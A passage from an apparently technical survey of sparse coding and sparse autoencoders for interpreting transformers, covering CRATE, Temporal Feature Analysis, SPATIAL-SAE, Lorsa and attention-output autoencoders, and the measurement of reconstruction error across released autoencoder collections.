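where D̂ is the second dictionary. This is an ordinary feed-forward layer with a shared bias. The second ISTA step, in which overlapping atoms inhibit each other, is the main thing that sets the block apart. Yang and colleagues did not test the block without it, so how much that step contributes is unclear. And because D̂ can differ from D, the code no longer has to reconstruct the activation at all.

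The results are weaker on text. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a prediction loss of 2.85, compared with 3.37 for a CRATE with 60 million and 3.14 for a CRATE-α with 120 million. CRATE-α's perplexity was thus about a third higher than GPT-2's, though Yang and colleagues had completed only 55% of the planned training steps.

### What the interpretability scores measure

Yang and colleagues measured interpretability with MaskCut, which uses a network's activations to outline the objects in an image. The networks had learned only to classify images. The score is average precision, which would be 100 if every predicted outline were correct.

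| Model | Segmentation score |
|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.4 |
| CRATE-Base | 1.0 |
| CRATE-α-Base | 1.1 |
| CRATE-α-Large | 1.4 |

CRATE's scores are more than twice as high as ViT's and rise with model size, but all of them are very low in absolute terms. A good score shows that patches of the same object have similar activations. Researchers want each neuron or atom in a sparse autoencoder to respond to one recognisable thing, which these scores don't measure.

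### Do the layers optimise the objective?

Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ and the share of non-zero entries at each layer, using 1,000 images. Both fell through most of the layers, and the decline was clearer after training than before. The team concluded that the layers do what they were designed to do.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the derivation. The coding rate of a subspace is a sum of terms ½ log μ, where the numbers μ are eigenvalues of I + γG_k. Near μ = 1, such a term is approximately

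½(μ − 1) − ¼(μ − 1)².

Reducing the first part lowers μ, but reducing the second part alone raises it, because the second part has a minus sign. CRATE's attention step keeps the second part and drops the first, because the first would have shrunk the old activations.

A single one-dimensional token shows the effect. Let the token be u = 1 and γ = ½, so the coding rate is ½ log(1 + ½u²), or about 0.20. An exact gradient step of size one moves u to 0.67 and lowers the rate to 0.10. A step using both parts of the approximation moves u to 0.75 and lowers the rate to 0.12. A step using only the second part moves u to 1.25 and raises the rate to 0.29.

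Hu and colleagues also found that Rᶜ increased at every step in a stack of 12 attention steps with random perpendicular bases and 196 random tokens. They measured Rᶜ with the same bases before and after each step. The layer-by-layer results of Yu and colleagues don't rule this out, because each CRATE layer has its own subspaces. A lower Rᶜ in the next layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attention step compressed anything.

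The results are more favourable to CRATE when the ISTA step is included. In untrained 12-layer networks, the full quantity that CRATE should minimise, λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, fell through roughly the first nine layers and then rose. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU does some of the compressing. Training raised the quantity in nearly every layer, which they explain as the network recovering information lost to excessive compression. Yu and colleagues had reported that training helps the layers optimise their goals. The findings may be compatible, because Yu and colleagues plotted Rᶜ and sparsity separately, left out R and used different images. Still, training that improves the network's performance on its task but worsens its score on its supposed objective is hard to reconcile with the claim that the objective explains the network.

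Hu and colleagues also trained four versions of CRATE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images:

| Matrix applied to the heads' outputs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The bases U, as derived | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| The bases with a minus sign, which reduces Rᶜ | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| The transpose of the bases | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| A free matrix W, as in CRATE | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Correcting the sign helps a great deal, which is some evidence for the objective. But transposing the bases, which the theory doesn't justify, helps more, and the free matrix W does best. The free matrix also complicates the criticism because W can learn the minus sign, so whether attention in a trained CRATE compresses or expands the tokens depends on the learned W.

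The objective may still be useful as a measurement. Across trained networks of one width, its average across layers predicted the gap between training and validation loss better than 22 other measures, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The next best measure, based on the classifier's margin, reached 0.42. Adding the objective to the training loss improved accuracy in all four versions, but only by 0.1 points for CRATE itself on either dataset. Hu and colleagues limit these conclusions to the CRATE family because the objective is not clearly defined when queries, keys and values come from separate matrices, as they do in ordinary transformers. Even a fully successful CRATE would therefore not show that attention layers in ordinary transformers perform sparse coding.

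### Sparse coding for rules made of parts

CRATE uses sparse coding to make activations simpler, while *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (2025) uses it to help a transformer work out a rule from examples. In each task, modelled on the visual puzzles in the RAVEN dataset, the network sees L − 1 examples that follow a hidden rule and must produce the next one. Every rule combines operations from a finite set, so a network that has learned the operations could in principle handle new combinations.

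The paper reformulates the transformer using sparse coding, X ≈ SD, where the rows of X, S and D are the inputs, codes and atoms. Attention already computes a product of this form, with its weights as S and its values as D. But its values change with the context, so the third value in one puzzle has no fixed relation to the third value in another. With a learned dictionary, a coefficient refers to the same atom in every example, which makes it possible to compare how different examples are put together.

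## Sparse dictionaries that use attention across tokens

A standard sparse autoencoder computes each token's code from that token's activation alone, although the language model's attention layers have already added information from earlier tokens to that activation. The autoencoder's loss doesn't compare the codes of different tokens either. Some newer dictionaries use attention to incorporate neighbouring tokens' activations. Others are designed to explain the language model's own attention layers.

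### The independence prior

Over a text of T tokens, the loss of a standard autoencoder is a sum with one term per token,

Σₜ (‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)),

where R is a sparsity penalty such as L1 or L0. In the probabilistic interpretation of sparse coding, the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior, so a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ)).

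A prior of this form treats the codes as independent draws from a single distribution. Lubana, Rager and colleagues make this point in *Priors in Time* and show that it also holds for TopK and BatchTopK. Shuffling the tokens of a text together with their codes shows the same thing, because the loss doesn't change.

The prior doesn't force the codes to be independent. If two neighbouring activations are similar, an encoder will usually give them similar codes. But when several codes reconstruct an activation about equally well, the loss doesn't favour the one that fits the surrounding tokens.

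To show that real activations violate the prior, Lubana and colleagues examined Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on a large public text collection. They projected each activation onto the span of the activations before it, which means finding the weighted sum of earlier activations that comes closest to it. With 500 tokens of context, this explained up to 80% of the variance. Even unrelated vectors would explain some of the variance, since 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions capture about 22% of a randomly oriented vector. The 500 weights are also fitted to the current activation, so the share that one could predict from the earlier activations alone is probably much smaller than 80%.

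They also found that the similarity between tokens a fixed distance apart changes over the course of a text, and that activations seem to spread over more directions at later positions. They estimated the number of directions as one divided by the average squared cosine similarity between activations from different texts at the same position. They interpreted the increase as later activations containing more concepts, which would make a constant L0 a poor fit. However, the estimate measures variety across texts rather than the number of concepts in each activation. If every activation contained exactly one concept, drawn with equal probability from k perpendicular ones, the estimate would be k even though each code had an L0 of 1.

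The evidence for correlation between tokens is stronger than the evidence for growing codes. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in more dimensions than the code has active atoms, an accurate autoencoder must switch atoms between nearby points. This switching is one possible cause of feature splitting, in which several atoms each represent part of a single concept.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

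Lubana and colleagues propose a method that splits the code at token t into a predictable part pₜ and a novel part nₜ, so that

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ).

Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, computes the parts in three steps:

1. Encode the current activation and all earlier ones with a linear map and a ReLU.
2. Apply attention, with the current token's encoding as the query and the earlier ones as keys and values. The result is pₜ.
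3. Subtract Dpₜ from xₜ and pass the residual through an ordinary sparse encoder, nₜ = σ(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dpₜ)), where σ is TopK or BatchTopK.

The loss is the squared error of the whole reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty on the novel part. The keys and values come from the text, unlike in Wang and colleagues' sparsemax autoencoder.

Encoding a residual can help the encoder choose the right atoms. Suppose the input is x = (2, 1, 0) in the four-atom dictionary, and attention over the context returns the code (2, 0, 0, 0), which uses only d₁. The residual is (0, 1, 0), and its inner products with the atoms are 0, 1, 0.4 and 0. If the novel code has one active atom, that atom is d₂, and the total code is the correct (2, 1, 0, 0), which a one-pass encoder misses. Real attention returns an average of imperfect codes, so the residual will rarely isolate the remaining atom this exactly.

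"Predictable" is a slightly generous name, because the current activation supplies the query and so helps decide which earlier tokens to average.

### Reconstruction with context

Lubana and colleagues trained the method and several ordinary autoencoders on one billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They also trained a version with only the predictable part. The NMSE on three kinds of text was:

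| Text | TopK | BatchTopK | Predictable part only | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.34 | 0.139 |
| Web pages | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.36 | 0.139 |
| Code | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.38 | 0.152 |

Temporal Feature Analysis does about as well as BatchTopK, but it has an advantage in this comparison because its predictable code, which it adds to the sparse novel code, has no limit on L0.

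The predictable part supplies 74% to 80% of the reconstruction's norm but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explains 64% to 66%. Lubana and colleagues say that the predictable part's share of about 80% agrees with their earlier result for 500 tokens of context, but that earlier result was a share of variance, not norm.

Much of the predictable part may be the mean activation, which can be predicted without context. On stories, BatchTopK had an NMSE of 0.152 and left 28% of the variance unexplained. If both numbers are based on the same squared error, the mean accounts for nearly half of the data's squared length. On web pages, the same calculation gives about a third.

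### Slow changes, events and ambiguous sentences

The main evidence for the method concerns what the predictable codes represent. Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the activations along each story into slow and fast changes, each with about half of the signal's energy. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each half with the pattern in the codes. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 for a perfect match.

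| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The separation is clear, but some of it follows from the architecture, because averaging over earlier tokens smooths any signal. A moving average of ordinary autoencoder codes would also change slowly, so it would be a useful baseline.

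The test on event boundaries has a similar problem. GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and labeled the events. Two tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than two tokens from different events. Novel codes and ordinary autoencoder codes generally had low similarity in both cases. Clustering a story's tokens by their predictable codes grouped them roughly by event, whereas clustering by ordinary codes grouped occurrences of the same word, such as "and", from all over the story. But tokens in the same event are also closer together in the text, so any code that changes slowly would show some of this pattern. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances would help separate the effect of events from the effect of distance.

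Readers at first misparse garden-path sentences. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until "the boat" shows that it is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, and measured how similar these averages were. The similarities were nearly the same in both versions for the predictable codes but changed considerably for the other codes. In several examples, clustering the predictable codes also grouped the words by the correct parse, whereas clustering ordinary codes grouped them by the misleading one.

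The team concludes that the predictable codes capture the correct parse. The stable similarities are weak evidence for this, since a code that responds little to individual words would also be stable. Gemma also processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't yet reflect "the boat".

One experiment tested whether the codes affect the model's predictions. The team assigned nine words to a 3-by-3 grid and gave Gemma a 500-token random walk over it, from which the model learned to predict neighbouring words. They then replaced the last token's representation with that of another word and checked whether the predictions moved to that word's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words when they used predictable codes, for two of those four when they used novel codes, and for none when they used ordinary autoencoder codes.

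### Remaining assumptions and a dense code

Temporal Feature Analysis still assumes that the novel parts are independent across tokens, and its single attention layer may miss some dependencies. Training also failed in many runs on Llama, where the novel part suddenly took over and the predictable part contributed nothing, until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. At a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part never became dominant. The researchers suspect that late layers discard context that is no longer useful for predicting the next token, in which case ordinary autoencoders may suit those layers better.

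The predictable code isn't sparse, which is a bigger problem for interpreting individual atoms. In Gemma, it uses about 2,000 of roughly 10,000 atoms, and the other 8,000 mostly contribute to the novel code. Lubana and colleagues argue that the predictable code is sparse in another sense, because the codes across a text have an effective rank of only 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel codes. Low rank makes the codes easier to plot and cluster, but it doesn't give any single atom a meaning. The method relies on the novel code for features that a person can interpret one at a time, which include familiar kinds, such as features for slang or universities.

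### Neighbouring patches in images

The same argument applies to images, where an object usually covers several adjacent patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that ordinary autoencoders often split a region such as a lawn between several atoms and leave holes in each atom's activation map. They also test whether neighbours matter, with random patches from the same image as a good control. In the image model DINOv2, a patch's real neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches.

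Their SPATIAL-SAE gives each patch i a smooth code sᵢ and a local code rᵢ, both sparse. To compute the smooth code, the encoder applies attention to the neighbouring patches and uses their mean as the query, so it doesn't see patch i itself. It then computes the local code from the residual. The loss uses a graph that connects adjacent patches. For each pair of connected patches i and j, it adds

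(μ/2)(‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²)

with a connection weight of one, and a further term keeps the local codes from growing without limit. This encourages smooth codes to agree and local codes to differ. For example, smooth coefficients of 2 and 0 for the same atom on adjacent patches cost 2μ more than coefficients of 1 and 1, although the L1 norm is the same.

Mencattini and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known concepts, using 300 settings and four activation functions. SPATIAL-SAE recovered the concepts better on average than the matching ordinary autoencoder in 288 of the 300 settings. It did better in every comparison with TopK and BatchTopK, but in only 86% with ReLU. Reconstruction was worse in every setting for these three functions and better in every setting for JumpReLU. The loss on neighbouring patches accounts for some of the improvement, since adding it to an otherwise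 identical model raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points.

On DINOv2's activations, the best TopK feature for each labelled class averaged 65.4% of a supervised classifier's F1 score, up from 57.5%. Reconstruction was again worse. The ordinary autoencoder's advantage in explained variance was 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and 0.37 for patterns that vary quickly. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because most concepts cover whole regions, but small objects and edges also vary quickly, so a user who cares about them could lose important detail.

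### Autoencoders on attention outputs

The methods above use attention to build a better dictionary, but one can also build a dictionary for the language model's own attention layers. A head's output at token i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j and vⱼ is that token's value vector. The sum runs over token i and the tokens before it.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) concatenated the outputs of all heads in a layer and trained a ReLU autoencoder on the resulting vector. A feature can therefore combine several heads. Each atom has one segment per head, and the segment's norm indicates how much that head contributes to the feature.

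The method can also trace a feature back to earlier tokens. The feature's score is an inner product with the heads' outputs, which are themselves weighted sums of value vectors. Leaving out the biases, the score is

Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ(wₕ·vʰⱼ),

where wₕ is the segment of the feature's encoder row for head h. Each term is the contribution of token j through head h.

In GPT-2 Small, the autoencoders used an average of 3 to 21 active atoms, depending on the layer. Putting the reconstructions back into the model preserved 76% to 99% of each layer's contribution to prediction, measured against setting the layer's output to zero. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 random live features per layer and found about 80% interpretable. For one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, 66% of features were interpretable, and the autoencoder used 90 active atoms.

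Some features perform *induction*, continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. For instance, if a text contains "blackboard", one feature activates when "black" appears again and raises the probability of "board". Kissane and colleagues also examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

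These autoencoders can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. The formula above takes the weights Aʰᵢⱼ as given, but the model computes them from queries and keys, which aren't inputs to the autoencoder. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question. The model has to select one answer to attend to, so the interesting reasoning is in the attention weights. Circuit tracing, which follows a prediction back through a model's features, often has the same limitation. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) replaces feed-forward layers with transcoders but treats the attention weights as constants.

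### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

A single operation may also be spread over several attention heads, just as superposition spreads a feature over several neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found evidence of this with a dictionary whose features could each use a combination of heads. Limiting each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that the original heads are the wrong units to interpret.

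He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, therefore replace the whole attention layer with a much wider one called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. Each Lorsa head reads and writes along a single direction:

1. It computes attention weights Aʰᵢⱼ from queries and keys in the usual way.
2. It takes one number from each token, the inner product of a learned vector with that token's activation.
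3. It averages these numbers using the attention weights, which gives its coefficient zʰᵢ.
4. If the coefficient is among the K largest at token i, the head adds zʰᵢ times its output vector to the layer's output.

For example, if a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens whose numbers are 2 and 0, its coefficient is 1.8. The output vectors are the atoms, and the coefficients form a TopK code. Unlike in an ordinary autoencoder, each coefficient depends on several tokens. Lorsa also predicts the original layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an autoencoder receives the output it reconstructs.

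He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

The last row matters for interpretation because Lorsa heads share queries and keys to save parameters, in groups of 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Heads in a group attend to the same tokens and differ only in what they read and write. He and colleagues say that such a group is almost identical to one ordinary head, apart from the sparsity constraint. Lorsa thus has thousands of output directions but far fewer attention patterns. Even with this sharing, it uses eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

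### What the Lorsa heads do

Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known attention heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", others complete abbreviations in parentheses, and another continues a sequence of numbers. Some heads in Llama attend to words on one topic, such as the presidency, from every later token in the passage.

The clearest example is arithmetic in Llama, where several heads together represent each number. For the prompt "36+62=", three active heads retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits from 4 to 6, and one to final digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way: one responds to a final digit of 2, one to numbers from 55 to 99, and one to numbers from 38 to 63.

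To compare interpretability more broadly, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe heads and features from Pythia, then used the descriptions to predict when each was active and which earlier tokens contributed. In 24 comparisons with attention-output autoencoders of the same size, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa heads and autoencoder features were about equally easy to describe on this test. Lorsa's advantage is that each head has an attention pattern to examine, though other heads may share it.

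About half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia come mainly from one original attention head, a quarter combine two, and the rest combine three or more, according to estimates in an appendix. This supports the idea that operations are spread over several heads, although the main text puts the share of Lorsa heads that correspond to several original heads at only about 25%.

Lorsa's error is only slightly lower when it learns new attention patterns than when it keeps the original ones. It left 11.3% of the variance unexplained with queries and keys learned from scratch, and 12.4% with the original ones.

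One remaining problem is that most Lorsa heads are inactive, as are most features of comparable attention autoencoders. The two methods' errors are also correlated, which suggests that both miss some of the same structure. Finally, Lorsa handles each layer separately, but some operations may span layers, because Jermyn and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on two attention layers together needed about half as many active atoms as two separate ones for the same error.

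The choice of where to attend is the hardest part to simplify. Lorsa's error rose sharply when He and colleagues reduced the queries and keys below the original heads' 64 dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble rebuilding attention patterns from pairs of query and key features, each using a single direction. They struggled to reach an NMSE of about 0.25 with a reasonably sparse code, and roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They had also tried a wide replacement layer of their own, which produced some interpretable heads but was difficult to train.

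### Tracing attention through features

Newer work keeps the attention patterns complex but explains them with features of the tokens involved. Ignoring position and scaling, a head's score for tokens i and j is xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B combines its query and key matrices. If zᵢₘ is the coefficient of atom m at token i, replacing both activations with their reconstructions gives

Σₘ Σₙ zᵢₘzⱼₙ(dₘᵀBdₙ).

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With 50 active features at each token there are 2,500 pairs, so the explanation is useful only if a few of them dominate. A large term also doesn't necessarily direct attention to token j, because adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the softmax output.

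In 2026 the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, combined it with transcoders to build what it calls Complete Replacement Models. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can trace predictions of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B through both kinds of component and see which query and key features contribute most to a Lorsa head's attention. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. Neither page reports how accurately the replacement model reproduces the original model's behaviour. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has also introduced a way to decompose attention computations within its circuit-tracing graphs.

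## How well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations

A sparse autoencoder's features explain only the part of an activation that they reconstruct. The rest can still affect the language model's predictions, so researchers usually report the reconstruction error alongside the features. A single error figure is hard to interpret, though, because it depends on the L0, the number of atoms, the training data and the layer as well as the method.

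### Comparisons at equal sparsity

To compare methods fairly, one trains each at several L0 values, with the same layer, data and number of atoms. Plotting error against L0 gives one curve per method, and a method is better wherever its curve is lower.

Comparing single points instead can reverse a ranking. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations. With M atoms, of which k are active, it is

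FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k · ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

For two dictionary sizes and two values of k, the formula gives these errors:

| Atoms | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.474 | 0.393 |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.336 |

At equal k, the larger dictionary has clearly lower error. But the small dictionary's error at k = 128 is 0.393 and the large one's at k = 32 is 0.419, so comparing those two results could suggest that extra atoms do harm. Differences in sparsity can also reverse the ranking of two activation functions, so the missing L0 in the sparsemax autoencoder's text experiments is a serious problem.

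The other standard measurement is the language model's prediction loss with the reconstructions put back. Many papers convert it into a share of *loss recovered*,

(H₀ − H*)/(H₀ − H),

where H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. A perfect autoencoder scores 1. But zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so H₀ is very high and even a poor autoencoder scores close to 1. If H were 3 and H₀ were 13, a score of 98% would still mean an increase in loss of 0.2, or about 22% in perplexity.

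### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao and colleagues' 2024 formula splits reconstruction error into a part that shrinks as the dictionary grows and a part that stays constant. Doubling the number of atoms reduces the shrinking part by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128. The constant part is 0.199 at k = 32 and 0.177 at k = 128. At k = 32, the constant part makes up nearly half of the error for the larger dictionary in the table.

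Gao and colleagues had not been sure such a constant would exist. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, or in the extreme case plain noise. They also point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active atom, by having an atom in every direction. The constant therefore can't be a true limit, and describes only dictionaries of the sizes people can train.

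Larger dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as M to the power 0.65, so ten times as many atoms took about 4.5 times as many tokens. If the computation per token is proportional to M, total computation rises about 45-fold. The problem is worse for larger language models, which need more atoms to reach the same error at a fixed k, and whose error falls more slowly as atoms are added.

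The largest autoencoder in the paper had 16 million atoms and trained on 40 billion tokens from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues prefer this second measure, which gives a better idea of how much is missing. Loss falls slowly with compute, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, and the 10% figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities.

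### Seven methods under the same conditions

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest matched comparison. They trained more than 200 autoencoders on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. For each of seven methods, they used about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms and target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Methods that control sparsity through a penalty can miss these targets, so one has to compare whole curves across L0 values.

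P-annealing, one of the seven methods, gradually makes the L1 penalty more like L0 during training. Another is the Matryoshka autoencoder, described earlier as a design for hierarchies. It trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself, and does the same for successively larger parts, up to the whole dictionary.

For the largest dictionaries on Gemma, the order by loss recovered at an L0 below 100 was:

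1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. p-annealing
7. ReLU

With 100 to 500 active atoms, most of these differences nearly disappeared, and only p-annealing and ReLU remained clearly worse. The activation function therefore matters most for very sparse codes. This makes sense because when few atoms are active, each wrong choice or shrunken coefficient adds more error.

Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 atoms generally improved loss recovered for every method. Karvonen and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, so the larger dictionaries used more computation but were trained on fewer tokens per atom. The larger dictionaries might have improved more with longer training.

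The benchmark also includes a principal component analysis baseline, which reconstructs every activation perfectly, but only because it uses about as many components as the activation has dimensions (2,304 for Gemma-2-2B). Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard the curve of error against sparsity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder. For example, Matryoshka came fifth on this measure but first on most of the benchmark's other measures at the usual L0 values.

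### Newer open collections

Since then, companies have released autoencoders for much larger sets of models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between 16,000 and a million atoms, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection on 19 December. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven Qwen models from Alibaba, with an L0 of 50 or 100.

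Some of the Gemma autoencoders received extra training aimed at the language model's predictions. The loss in this phase is

(E + αβK)/(1 + β), with α = E/K,

where E is the squared reconstruction error and K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the reconstructions change the predicted probabilities of the next token. The number β sets the weight of the predictions, and β = 0 gives ordinary training. Because training treats α as a constant, the loss always has the same value as E, but its gradient also pushes K down. The autoencoder can then give up accuracy in directions that the model hardly uses.

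The Qwen3 collection from He and colleagues shows why this could help. On average across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the share of variance explained but generally improved the prediction loss. The additional active atoms presumably represented directions that contribute little variance but matter for prediction.

In the same model, autoencoders on the residual stream and the feed-forward layers preserved predictions better than those on attention outputs. In both cases, autoencoders on the first two layers did well, those on the next few did much worse, and results gradually recovered in later layers. On attention outputs, dictionaries of 65,000 atoms were less reliable than those of 16,000. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionaries split features too finely. But a large dictionary could contain all the atoms of the small one,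 so at least part of the problem must come from training.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much training data matters, using BatchTopK autoencoders with about 64,000 atoms on Qwen3-8B:

| Training tokens | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 85.6 | 98.4% |
| 25 million | 86.1 | 98.6% |
| 50 million | 85.8 | 98.6% |
| 500 million | 87.2 | 98.9% |

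The L0 values are close enough for a fair comparison. A hundredfold increase in data reduced the unrecovered share from 1.6% to 1.1%. Doubling the L0 to 170 with only 5 million tokens recovered 98.7%, slightly more than training on 50 million tokens did at the original L0.

In another row of the same table, with 5 million tokens chosen by a different method, loss recovered was only 96.8%, but L0 had also fallen to 63.4. The table doesn't show how much of the drop in loss recovered came from the choice of tokens and how much from the sparser codes.

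Even the FVU can mislead if a few activations are enormous, as they often are in language models. Suppose 999 ordinary activations each have a squared distance of 1 from the mean and a squared error of 0.3, and one more has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 10. The FVU of the ordinary activations is 0.3, but the one large activation lowers the FVU of the whole set to about 310/10,999, or 0.03.

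*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore lists a "content" FVU next to the total FVU for 44 released autoencoders, including those of Gemma Scope 2. Collections differ in how they treat these activations. Qwen-Scope filters out activations with large norms but does not specify the threshold, so one can't safely compare its published errors with those of other collections.

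### What the remaining error contains

If the error consisted only of rare features that the dictionary lacks, adding atoms would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by trying to predict the error vector x − x̂ from x with a single linear map.

In the four-atom dictionary, suppose inputs have the form z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ but the autoencoder has learned only d₁. The error is then z₂d₂, which a linear map can compute from the second entry of x. If the autoencoder has also learned d₂ but sets coefficients below 1.5 to zero, the error is z₂d₂ for weak inputs and zero for strong ones, which no linear map can reproduce. Missing features therefore tend to produce error that is linear in the input, while thresholds and other nonlinear effects do not.

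Engels and colleagues used released autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations, and held out 97,000 of them for testing. The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the autoencoder. Shrinkage would also produce a linearly predictable error, since that error would point along x. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

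The linearly predictable share of the error was smaller for wider dictionaries, as one would expect if the extra atoms had captured missing features. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error was a roughly constant share of the activations' variance at a fixed L0, across dictionaries that differed greatly in size. For example, a hypothetical FVU of 0.30 that is half linearly predictable and one of 0.20 that is a quarter linearly predictable both have a nonlinear part of 0.15.

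In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width. A higher L0 also reduced it, so it isn't a fixed amount of noise in the activations. If the trends in the middle layers continued, very large dictionaries would still have all of the nonlinear error and some of the linear error. A small autoencoder's error on a token was a good predictor of a larger autoencoder's error on the same token.

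Engels and colleagues then tested whether the two parts differ. They took an autoencoder with 16,000 atoms, for which the parts were about equally large, and trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automatic interpretability test. These modest gaps support a difference in degree, but they don't show that the nonlinear part lacks learnable features.

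The nonlinear part of the error also worsens the language model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and recomputed the codes with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, using the same number of active atoms. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that computing codes separately for each input helps little when the dictionary was trained with a one-pass encoder. A different encoder during training might still have produced a better dictionary.

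Information from earlier in the network helped somewhat more. Reconstructions of the preceding layer and of the attention and feed-forward outputs each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, most of which is still unexplained.

### Why the most accurate dictionary can mix concepts

A lower error at the same L0 would be good news for interpretation if the most accurate dictionary always had one atom per concept. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that it need not. They borrow two terms from the theory of data compression: the *rate* is the average L0 and the *distortion* is the mean squared error. To these they add *polysemanticity*, which is the average over all atoms of

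1 − (the atom's largest squared cosine similarity with any true concept).

An atom that points along a single concept contributes 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes ½.

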